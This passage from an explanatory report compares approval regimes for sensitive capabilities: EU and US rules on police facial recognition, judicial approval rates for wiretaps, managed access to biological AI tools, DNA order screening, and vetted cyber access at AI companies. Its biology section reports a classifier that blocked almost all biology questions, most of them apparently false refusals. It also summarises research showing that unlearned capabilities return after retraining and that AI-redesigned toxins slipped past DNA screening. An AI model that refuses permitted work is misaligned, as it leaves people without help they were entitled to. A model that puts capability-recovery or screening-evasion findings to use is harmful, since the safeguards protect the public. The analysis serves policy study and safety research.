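These explanations are partly guesswork because neither company has fully explained its reasoning publicly, but they fit OpenAI's later rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) required approval for national security and intelligence uses, which involve few customers and high stakes. Since 20 November 2026, its policies have also required approval for law enforcement uses and for intermediaries that give other people direct access to its models. An intermediary can make it harder for OpenAI to see who is using a model. Ordinary products built on OpenAI's models still need no general approval, though the company separately vets users of its strongest cybersecurity capabilities.

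### What outsiders can confirm

The forms, dates and published rules are documented, and developers described the GPT-3 review while going through it. There is much less evidence about whether either company's review worked. OpenAI's announcements contain no refusal rate, only the claim about the "overwhelming majority", and no estimate of the harm the review prevented. The company also gave no error rates for the monitoring that replaced the review. IT Pro asked OpenAI whether it would keep reviewing individual projects, but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* in 2021.

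Microsoft's headline figures count reviews, not how many uses the reviewers refused or changed, or whether those decisions prevented any harm. The claim that Microsoft declined some applications comes from the company itself. One commentator told TechTarget in 2022 that Limited Access would not end potential abuse or bias in facial recognition, which was a reasonable opinion but not a test of the approval process.

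An outside auditor could learn more by taking random samples of applications, as the inspector general did with insurers' denials. The auditor could then check whether approved customers had kept to their stated purpose and whether refused applicants were legitimate.

OpenAI's newest approvals may be no easier to check. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI plans to document its decisions to build up "case law", and to share what it learns within the company. That could make its reviewers more consistent, but outsiders can use the precedents to judge the approval process only if OpenAI publishes them.

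## Authorisation of police facial recognition

Microsoft decides which customers may use its facial recognition service and for what purposes, but an approved customer can then use it repeatedly. European Union law is stricter with the police. Article 5 of the AI Act requires them to get approval from a court or another independent authority each time they want to identify people in a crowd through live cameras. This is a clear example of per-use authorisation in AI law, and the approving body, unlike an AI company, makes no money from granting approval.

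The Act calls the technology "real-time remote biometric identification". Cameras film passers-by, and software measures each face and compares it with the faces on a watchlist. If two faces are similar enough, the software alerts an officer. It checks everyone who walks past, including thousands of people whom the police have no reason to suspect.

### What Article 5 allows

Article 5 bans the police from using the technology in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as narrow. Police may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to try to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to someone's life or safety. Finally, they may use it to look for a suspect or a convicted offender if the crime carries a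 maximum sentence of at least four years and is on a list that includes murder, rape and armed robbery.

Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it. That law must specify which purposes and crimes it covers and how police apply for approval. A country may allow fewer purposes than the Act does, or none. It must send its rules to the European Commission within 30 days of adopting them.

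According to the text that Prighter reproduces, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must consider the seriousness, likelihood and scale of both the harm that would occur if they did not use it and the consequences of using it for the rights and freedoms of everyone concerned. *Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary of the article, adds that each use must be limited in time, place and the persons it covers. The authority may approve only what is strictly necessary in all three respects.

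### A search for a missing child

Suppose a seven-year-old girl disappears from a railway station on a Saturday afternoon, in a country where the law allows police to use live facial recognition to search for missing people.

1. The police force has already assessed how its system affects fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces an exception for urgent cases, in which police may start before registering the system if they complete the registration without undue delay.
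2. A detective sends a judge a request with reasons. The girl's face would be the only one on the watchlist, and the cameras would run at three stations on the same line from 5 p.m. until midnight.
3. The judge weighs the danger to the girl against the intrusion on perhaps 60,000 travellers. The judge might ask why officers cannot simply watch the footage, or remove one station because no train from the first had stopped there.
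4. If the evidence shows that the search is necessary and proportionate, the judge approves it within those limits. The decision binds the police.
5. When the software reports a match, an officer goes to look. Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on anyone from the software's output alone, which protects the man holding the girl's hand if he turns out to be her uncle.
6. The force notifies two national bodies of the search: the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act.

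If the police can't reach a judge in time, they may start using facial recognition and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory text, restricts this to urgent situations. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* specifies that the need must make it "effectively and objectively impossible" to obtain approval beforehand. If the judge refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and the results.

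By the time of a refusal on Sunday morning, the cameras would already have scanned all of Saturday's travellers. Deleting the results would prevent the police from using them later, and the prospect of a refusal may make the police more careful next time, but neither would undo the search. The Act allows this because the girl could die while the police waited for authorisation. The urgent procedure would be harder to defend for a suspect the police had been seeking for months, since they would have had plenty of time to apply.

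If a witness names a man who led the girl away, the police would probably need further approval to add his face to the watchlist, because the authorisation is limited to particular persons. They would then be looking for a suspect as well as a missing child, so the judge would have to check that the national law covers kidnapping.

Police already have the cameras and software, so they are technically able to start a search without approval. A judge relies on them to obey and on other authorities to discover any violations, whereas an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can block an unapproved request. The two national bodies therefore send the Commission annual reports that include the number of decisions on requests and their results, and the Commission publishes the combined figures without sensitive operational details. Each member state decides how far its public authorities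 can be fined for breaking the rules.

### Searches of recorded footage

Police can also run the software on recordings, which the Act treats more leniently. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the difference is whether the comparison happens during filming or afterwards, on recorded footage.

Article 26(10) covers searches of recordings for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires police to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, but they don't need to show that the case was urgent. The article applies to criminal offences in general rather than to a list of serious ones. An administrative authority may decide instead of a judge if its decision is binding and a court can review it.

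There is also a large exemption for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, which myctrl.tools' *Article 26.10* shows needs no authorisation. If a shop's camera films a robber, police can compare his face with their photographs of people they have arrested, and get a name, without authorisation. They need authorisation if they then want to search a week of footage from the city's stations to see where he went. The exemption therefore covers the step at which the software is most likely to lead police to the wrong man, since they may have had no other reason to suspect him until then.

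Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. It also requires police to delete the personal data linked to a search if the authority refuses authorisation, and bars them from taking an adverse legal decision based only on the software's output.

Because the rule for recordings is easier, a force that expects a judge to refuse a live search could record the crowd and search the footage later. The Act is meant to prevent this by counting identification after "limited short delays" as real-time, but it does not define how long those delays can be. A delay would defeat the purpose of the search for the missing girl, but if police want to reconstruct a suspect's movements, a search the next day might be almost as useful as a live one.

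Police may not have to follow Article 26(10) until December 2027. It is one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, appears to have postponed it until then. The ban on live identification has applied since February 2025.

### Washington's warrants and Massachusetts's court orders

Two American states required judicial approval for police facial recognition before the EU did. A law Washington State passed in 2020 requires police to get a warrant before they identify people by their faces in real time or track them continuously, except in an emergency. To find a missing person, police need only a court order, which a judge may grant if the information is likely to be relevant to the search, so they have to prove less than they would for a suspect.

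Massachusetts also passed its law in 2020, as part of a wider police reform, and aimed it at a more common use of the technology. Police who want to match a photograph must send a written request to the state's vehicle registry, the state police or the FBI. They normally need a court order first. To get one, they must show reasonable grounds to believe that the result would be relevant and material to a criminal investigation. This is a lower standard than the probable cause that a search warrant requires. They don't need an order in an emergency or to identify a dead body.

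| | What needs approval | Who approves | Exceptions to prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 | Each live search | A court or independent authority | Urgent cases, if police apply within 24 hours |
| EU, Article 26(10) | Searching recordings for a particular suspect or offender | A court or administrative authority | Any case, if police apply within 48 hours; none needed for a first identification |
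| Washington | Live identification and continuous tracking | A judge | Emergencies |
| Massachusetts | Matching a face against official photographs | A judge | Emergencies and dead bodies |

The Massachusetts rule covers searches to identify a robber in a shop, which police in the EU could do without authorisation. Because police must go through another agency, the state also has a record of each search that doesn't depend entirely on the investigating officers. Massachusetts requires the number of searches to be published each year, but a count of completed searches doesn't show how often judges refused. Washington's law requires judges to report whether they granted, modified or denied each warrant, which is more useful for judging whether the warrant requirement has any effect.

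### The Metropolitan Police in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) authorises its own use of live facial recognition. A senior officer, normally a superintendent or above, approves each deployment, including its location and who is on the watchlist. The Met has used the technology operationally since 2020, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. It usually parks a van with cameras in a busy place and compares passers-by with a watchlist of people it is looking for. A single approval can therefore cover a search for many people, whereas Article 5 requires police to be looking for a specific person.

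The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), a summary of the force's annual report, says that deployments from September 2024 to September 2025 led to 962 arrests. More than a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The Met therefore scanned over 3,000 faces for each arrest and about 300,000 for each false alert. If every arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false.

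These are low error rates, though the police compiled the figures themselves. They also leave out people on the watchlist who walked past unrecognised.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. But a simple significance test would support that only if close to half of the people scanned were Black. The Met's finding may therefore depend on where it sent its vans, or it may have used a different test. Either way, the choice of location also determines who risks a false alert, and the officer who approves the location belongs to the force that wants to make the arrests.

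The Met has since tried fixed cameras. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* describes a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, that ended in March 2026. The Met attached cameras to lampposts and similar structures and made 173 arrests, or one for every 35 minutes of use, which implies about 100 hours of use. It said crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, this doesn't show that the cameras caused the fall.

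Thirty-seven of the Croydon arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions. Police in the EU probably could not have used live identification to make most of these arrests, because such breaches are not on the Act's list of crimes. A rule like Article 5 would also stop the Met from scanning a shopping street for anyone on a long watchlist, so some of the 962 arrests would have happened later by other means, or not at all. But it would also have prevented about three million scans, nearly all of people the Met was not looking for. Counting arrests and errors can't settle how much weight to give those scans.

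British courts have so far set the limits case by case. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The Metropolitan Police later defeated a legal challenge to its own use. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said the judgment confirmed that the force was acting lawfully, and put total arrests at more than 2,100. Parliament had passed no law specifically on facial recognition when the Met began using it, and police relied on their general powers, data protection law and their own policies. The government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025.

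### How often judges refuse

Requiring a judge's approval is better than letting the police approve their own requests only if judges sometimes refuse, or if the prospect of refusal changes what police ask for. Critics say that judges approve almost everything. American wiretaps are a good test of this claim because courts have kept records of them since 1968, and because police intercept calls in secret, so the judge hears only their side. A judge considering a request for a live facial search also hears only the police's side, since nobody in the crowd can argue against it.

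Federal and state judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps and 1,242 extensions of up to 30 days each in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Judges extended one wiretap in a drugs case ten times, for a total of 330 days. The number of wiretaps fell 24% from 2024, with the largest fall at the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog of cases the year before. There is no sign that stricter judges caused the overall fall.

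The report's summary omits the number of refusals, but *Title III Wiretap Orders*, from the privacy research organisation EPIC, lists yearly authorisations and refusals from 1968 to 2018. Over that period, judges authorised 73,006 wiretaps and refused 44, or about one request in 1,660. Refusals became rarer, falling from about one request in 380 up to 1980 to about one in 2,800 after that.

More recent figures from California are similar. The California Department of Justice's *Electronic Interceptions Report California 2025* records that judges approved all 317 applications, though they modified 11 orders. They also approved all 309 requests for extensions.

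### Why weak requests may never reach a judge

The secret American court that approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists received 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012 and refused 11. Clarke argues in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that such low refusal rates reveal little about whether judges do their job.

He argues that police and prosecutors choose which requests to file. An application takes time, and a refusal embarrasses lawyers who will appear before the same judges again. After thousands of requests, the lawyers know what the judges will accept, so they have little reason to submit anything weaker. The judges in that court also tell the government how they are likely to rule before it files the final version. The lawyers can then add evidence, ask for less or give up, and none of these appears in the statistics as a refusal.

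The court's newer figures support part of this. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that the government filed 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025 and that the court approved all of them. But court administrators also publish figures that cover both electronic surveillance and physical searches and start from the proposed applications, which the government must submit at least a week before the final ones.

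| The court's decision on 257 proposed applications, 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The judges changed or refused about four in ten proposed applications, although they approved every final application for electronic surveillance. Some of the changes may have been small, but judges who approved everything without reading it would not have made them.

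Clarke's argument is weaker for ordinary search warrants. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined more than 33,000 warrant applications that Utah police filed electronically over three years. Judges approved over 93% at the first attempt and 98% in the end. The electronic system recorded a median review time of three minutes, and judges opened, read and approved one warrant in ten within a minute. After accounting for the length and complexity of the applications, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had not read many of them carefully or in full. They also read a random sample of approved warrants and found some that judges clearly should not have approved.

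The Utah courts dispute this, saying in a statement quoted by KSL NewsRadio that the study contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods. A short review can still be adequate, since a judge who has seen hundreds of requests for blood tests from suspected drunk drivers may need only a minute for another. But if officers know that judges read quickly, they have less reason to drop weak requests, and Clarke's explanation depends on officers dropping them.

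A careful judge can also approve a search on false information. De Figueiredo and colleagues describe the case of Breonna Taylor, whom Louisville police shot dead in 2020 while searching her home with a warrant. According to reports they cite, the judge signed five warrants of that type in twelve minutes, and later investigations showed that officers had lied under oath to obtain this one. With more time, the judge might have noticed that the evidence was weak, but had no easy way to check the officers' sworn statements.

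Police may also have less reason to hold back weak requests for facial recognition than for wiretaps. The average wiretap cost $92,963 in 2025, so police have a strong reason to request one only when they expect results. Once a force owns facial recognition software, another search of recorded footage costs very little, so the work of applying may be the only thing that discourages a weak request.

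### Telling careful judges from careless ones

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a judge is strict or careless. For example, police in two counties might each want to make 1,000 searches a year, 200 of them unjustified. In the first county, the police know that the judge reads every request, so they drop 190 of the unjustified ones and file 810. The judge refuses eight of the ten unjustified requests that remain. In the second county, the police file all 1,000 and the judge refuses ten, all of them unjustified. Both judges approve 99% of requests, but the police make two unjustified searches in the first county and 190 in the second.

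The most direct way to tell these counties apart would be to count the requests that police or prosecutors abandoned and record why. The surveillance court's figures on proposed applications partly do this, but they omit requests that government lawyers rejected before contacting the court. California's justice department credits its perfect approval rate to the legal requirement that prosecutors first decide a wiretap is necessary and justified. It could support this claim by publishing how many police requests prosecutors turned down.

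Researchers could also have other judges decide a random sample of approved requests again, as the inspector general's doctors re-examined insurers' denials. Courts could go further and mix invented requests with known defects into the real ones, as Anthropic showed its testers dangerous commands to see whether they would notice. This would directly measure how careful judges are, but judges might object, and it would work only if they couldn't tell the invented requests from real ones.

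Records of what searches found are also useful. California publishes a short description of the outcome of each wiretap. One in Los Angeles led to the seizure of 160 kilograms of cocaine and $2.2 million, while several others produced no significant seizures. Riverside County obtained 104 orders and reported no arrests from them in 2025, although some investigations may still be going on. A failed search doesn't prove that the judge was careless, since a justified search can find nothing. But if a rota assigned requests to judges at random, searches approved by strict judges should succeed more often than those approved by lenient ones. If they didn't, the strict judges would probably be refusing good requests as often as bad ones.

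Wiretap refusals fell after 1980. Prosecutors may have learned what judges wanted, or judges may have become less demanding, and the yearly totals fit both explanations. The annual reports under Article 5 could have the same problem if they give only approvals and refusals. They would also need to count the requests that police withdrew, the searches that a judge shortened or narrowed, and the searches that found the person police were looking for.

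## Managed access to biological AI tools and DNA orders

A biological design is only information until someone makes it in a laboratory, and most laboratories buy the DNA they need from companies that build it to order. Gatekeepers can therefore try to stop misuse when someone asks to use an AI tool or its data, and again when someone orders DNA.

A vaccine researcher might face access checks both when she uses an AI model to design a protein that prepares the immune system for a new virus and when she orders DNA that encodes the protein. A model that helps her understand how a virus spreads could also help someone make a more harmful virus.

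In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that checking the content of requests works badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new design will do. A security company can test an exploit by running it on a test server, but testing a new protein may take weeks of laboratory work. They propose verifying users instead, through three tiers of identity checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules.

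### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a more detailed scheme. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) bases the strictness of the check on how dangerous the tool is and on whether the user downloads it or sends requests to a copy on someone else's server.

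| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
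| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

The requirement is stricter for downloading because a user with a full copy can remove its safeguards and share it, and the developer can't get it back. With an API, the developer can watch for odd patterns of use, recheck people who send unusually many requests and cut off access.

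Each level of checks builds on the one before. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a credible interest in biology. To establish a reason for access, the developer confirms the user's identity by call or government ID and looks for signs of scientific work, such as publications or conference talks. For a specific project, the developer also examines funding documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

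Even at the highest level, API users get standing access. Only people who want the full model have to describe a specific project, and their copy will still work after the project ends. Carter and Butchello suggest licences that forbid further sharing, or a protected server where users can work with the model but can't export it. The protected server seems much stronger, since a licence deters only people who fear being caught breaking it.

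Developers would assign the risk levels themselves, as drug makers once did with prescription labels. Carter and Butchello tell them to consider how their tool could be misused, and to think about a higher risk level if it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. They concede that many developers lack the expertise for a full risk assessment. Developers who want colleagues to adopt their tool also have a reason to rate it as safe.

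Managed access is particularly difficult with academic users, because most journals and many funders expect scientists to release their data and tools. The framework counts peer review, reproducing a result and building on earlier work as legitimate reasons for access, including to the full model. Sometimes a partial release is enough. For example, a journal's reviewers may be able to judge a new method from its code alone, while the developer restricts the trained model. Releasing the training data as well as the code provides less protection, because a competent user with enough computing power could rebuild the model.

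Some developers already give different users different levels of access, though often for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a version of Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, AlphaFold 3, through an API, but only academic and other non-commercial users may download the trained model.

Carter and Butchello developed the framework from interviews and a workshop, so its checks are informed suggestions, and no one has shown that they stop misuse. In the interviews, small organisations said that managing access involves hosting fees, legal fees and staff time. Academic developers often have no budget for any of these. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms that vet users on behalf of many developers. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans such a system for its own data and tools, with access tiered by their potential for misuse.

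### How IBBIS reviews requests for restricted data

One existing access control covers the data behind a study that Microsoft researchers and their partners published in *Science* in October 2025. Working only on computers, they found that AI tools could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that DNA companies' screening software missed them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months to find weaknesses and develop fixes, and published only after companies had widely adopted the fixes.

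Other scientists need the data and code to check the study, but a malicious reader could also learn from them. When the researchers consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, some urged full publication and others urged restraint. The researchers chose to let a separate nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), decide who can access the sensitive material.

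1. A scientist applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. The application concerns one or more tiers of material, which run from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.
4. An approved applicant signs an agreement written for that use, including a promise not to disclose the material, and then receives it.

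Microsoft's account omits the number of applications, the share the committee refused and how long decisions take, so outsiders can't judge how strict the review is. Carter and Butchello interviewed an unnamed organisation that was planning a very similar scheme. The organisation expected to spend staff time verifying each user, and possibly to pay lawyers to draft the agreements and deal with export controls.

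Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, so IBBIS doesn't need to approve applicants for their fees. But it also loses no income when it rejects a good applicant, which may make the committee too cautious. The scheme provides for releasing material once the danger has passed, which few of the other schemes have planned for. After approval, IBBIS relies on scientists to keep the agreement, because it can't monitor what they do with files on their own computers.

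This arrangement suits a small collection of specialised material, where a committee can review each application carefully. It would be hard to extend to a general AI model that thousands of biologists use every day.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer life scientists

OpenAI runs one programme for biologists who use its general models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the general models, requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. The research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI also asks about controls against misuse by insiders, including a named person who oversees access. Customers must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. An approved organisation may use the models repeatedly for the purposes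 in its application.

OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life sciences model, to qualified American business customers in April 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*). Since 11 September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and requires further review. It includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI has given to only a limited set of organisations.

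OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers, so it appears to treat vetting and monitoring as partial substitutes. It sets different biological safeguards for each tier but doesn't specify which requests only approved customers can make. A laboratory may therefore apply without knowing whether approval will unblock its work.

Approval covers only an organisation's internal research. A company may not build GPT-Rosalind into a product for outsiders, which would hide the final users from OpenAI. API access needs separate approval, although OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers it to academics and others working on defences such as medical countermeasures.

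According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and handed them to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, and the number of biology questions it blocked fell by about 85%.

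If the newly permitted questions were harmless, at least 85% of the original blocks were false refusals. Anthropic removed those blocks without asking anyone to apply or show identification. Improving the classifier was therefore far better for students and patients than a verification scheme would have been. It helped the vaccine researcher much less, because Anthropic designed the new classifier to keep blocking most dual-use research.

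In *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, Anthropic announced a programme, developed with the US government, to give scientists access to the advanced biology capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. It expected to open enrolment soon. Anthropic's older programme for scientists gives academic and nonprofit researchers free credits for its standard models, but no exemption from its usage policy.

Access can also depend on particular inputs. On the platform of Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, scientists need approval to work with restricted keywords or sequences. A review may take up to 30 days, according to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*. That delay could matter a great deal during an outbreak, though it matters little in a three-year project.

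### Separating one capability from the rest of a model

Filtering virology from the training data is the most reliable way to keep it out of a public model, but each set of permissions then needs its own expensive training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* proposes GRAM, a method intended to achieve the same result with a single run.

1. The developer sorts the training text into general material and restricted domains. In the main experiment, the domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.
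2. The developer adds a small module for each domain to every layer of the model, alongside a much larger core.
3. When the model trains on virology text, both the core and the virology module process it. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only about half the time, so much of the specialised knowledge collects in the module.
4. When the model trains on general text, training always adjusts the core. It occasionally switches on a random module too, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
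5. When a user sends a request, the provider switches on only the modules that the user has permission to use.

For an input *x*, each of these layers then computes a simple sum:

> Output = core(*x*) + *a* × virology(*x*) + *b* × cybersecurity(*x*) + *c* × nuclear physics(*x*) + *d* × Lisp(*x*)

Each of the letters *a* to *d* is 1 if the user has that permission and 0 if not. Four permissions give 16 combinations, so a provider could serve 16 kinds of user from one model.

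The researchers scored the modular model in each domain by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text in that domain equally well. A score of 1 means the modular model matches the ordinary one. The score should be near 1 for permitted domains and as low as possible for restricted ones.

In a small trial on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, and separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. On one topic that both were meant to lack, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered models 0.65. In the main experiment, with 800 million parameters and real scientific text, GRAM again roughly matched filtering. Filtering needed five times as much computing power because each of the five sets of permissions required its own training run.

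The score for a missing capability is probably as high as 0.61 because predicting any text depends largely on knowing ordinary language, which the core learns anyway. The gap between permitted and restricted domains widened as the researchers increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging for larger models.

They also compared GRAM with unlearning, which tries to remove a capability after the model has acquired it. They retrained each model on about half a million tokens (word fragments) of restricted text to see whether the capability would return. Retraining mostly restored what unlearning had removed, while GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did. An attacker with much more text could probably recover part of the capability from any of these models. This risk matters most if a developer deletes a model's dangerous modules and then releases its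 parameters, since anyone could then retrain it.

GRAM outperformed filtering most clearly when the researchers labelled only half of the training text. Filtering left unlabelled virology papers in the general material, and its average score on restricted domains was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM's score was lower apparently because a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs similar unlabelled text. Developers are unlikely to label an enormous training set perfectly, so this result may matter more in practice than the near-tie with perfect labels.

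GRAM is still far from ready for a provider to rely on. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and one score at 5 billion parameters did not fit the trend. They did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models can carry out dangerous tasks. Some capabilities may also overlap too much to separate. A vaccine developer and someone with bad intentions need much of the same virology, so a provider would have to grant or refuse both uses together.

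### Following a DNA order

Suppose the vaccine researcher now sends her design's DNA sequence to a supplier. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two kinds of check, one on the sequence and one on the customer.

1. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and regulated agents. It examines both the DNA and the protein that the DNA would produce.
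2. The supplier checks her identity, whether her institution is legitimate and whether her stated purpose is plausible.
3. If the sequence is similar enough to something in the databases, the software flags the order for further review. According to Carter and Butchello, suppliers often ask for documents about the institution and a signed approval from its biosafety officer at this stage.
4. The supplier makes and ships the DNA, asks for more information or refuses the order.

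DNA order screening is closer to per-use authorisation than anything OpenAI or Anthropic offers biologists, because the supplier checks each order. The reviewer also sees exactly what the customer will receive, not just a description of planned work.

Automated screening also reduces the number of decisions people have to make. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, flags 1% of them and spends $100 reviewing each flagged order. The reviews would cost $100,000, or $1 per order received, compared with $10m if a person reviewed every order. If the software flagged 5%, the cost would rise to $5 per order received. The delays would be uneven, because a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens might have most of its orders flagged, while one that studies yeast would rarely be affected.

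Sequence screening looks for resemblance to sequences in databases, so it is weaker against designs that resemble none of them. The *Science* study led suppliers to improve their software, but better design tools may recreate the problem. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* suggests that screening will probably need AI tools of its own. It also notes that laboratory tests have so far confirmed the function of only some of these redesigned proteins, so it is uncertain whether the others would work.

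Leakage depends on whether a refused customer can find a supplier that doesn't screen. The same paper reports that the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance and legislation on screening DNA orders. Where screening is only voluntary, a supplier that skips it saves the cost of reviewing orders and can deliver sooner than competitors that screen.

Governments have hesitated to impose that cost on their own companies. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated screening system meant to remove this obstacle. It keeps customers' sequences private and works with benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. Its developers argue that members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, may have a duty to require screening once it is free. They expect screening to prevent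 widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, although advances in protein design will gradually weaken it.

Checks on DNA orders can also catch someone who used an open-weight model or no AI at all. If the tool's gatekeeper and the DNA supplier each stopped 80% of malicious users, and their errors were independent, only 4% would get past both. But their errors are probably related, because both look for a credible institution and a plausible project. A malicious scientist at a respected university could satisfy both with the same true documents.

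### Researchers without a recognised institution

Relying on institutions also excludes some honest researchers. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly those in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A vaccine researcher at a two-year-old institute in Nairobi may have no well-known employer, few publications and no biosafety officer to sign a form.

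A scientist between jobs would struggle to qualify for either OpenAI programme, even if no one intended that, because both require an organisation to back the applicant. Academic laboratories at American universities have their own route to GPT-Rosalind, while the general route is for organisations with a business agreement.

Carter and Butchello's main remedy is to accept several kinds of evidence. An applicant without a well-known employer could point to membership of a research group, a conference talk or their institute's website, or give a reasonable explanation of their work. One of their interviewees wanted a person to make these judgements, because an automated check may reject anyone whose details don't fit the form. A funder could also vouch for its grantees, or a research network for its members, which would help a new institute that had already won a grant.

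Each alternative gives a dishonest applicant another way to get access, and an explanation is the easiest to fake. Accepting an explanation seems reasonable for a low-risk tool. For a high-risk tool, a phone call to a funder or collaborator would be harder to fake and would still not require the applicant to have a famous employer.

A free or cheap version of a model, hosted behind an API, might reach more researchers than an open download, even with an identity check, because laboratories need computers and specialists to run the full model themselves. But researchers have to trust whoever runs the service. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that scientists abroad might have difficulty using a platform run by the US government. Another warned that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding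 cuts or intimidation.

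## Verified access to cyber capabilities at OpenAI and Anthropic

A small security company can find it as hard as a new research institute does to prove that it is legitimate. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each built a programme to vet security companies of all sizes and others who defend computer systems. Both companies offer the public models that refuse or block much cybersecurity work, while approved users get models that refuse less. OpenAI started with an identity check open to individuals, and Anthropic started by admitting about 50 organisations.

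### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI announced its pilot on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), along with GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for cybersecurity at the time. Individuals could complete an automated identity check to get fewer refusals. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI expected other capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to benefit from its own models first.

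In April OpenAI added more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse less. The model could also examine a program for flaws or malware without its source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) said government agencies went through the same vetting as businesses.

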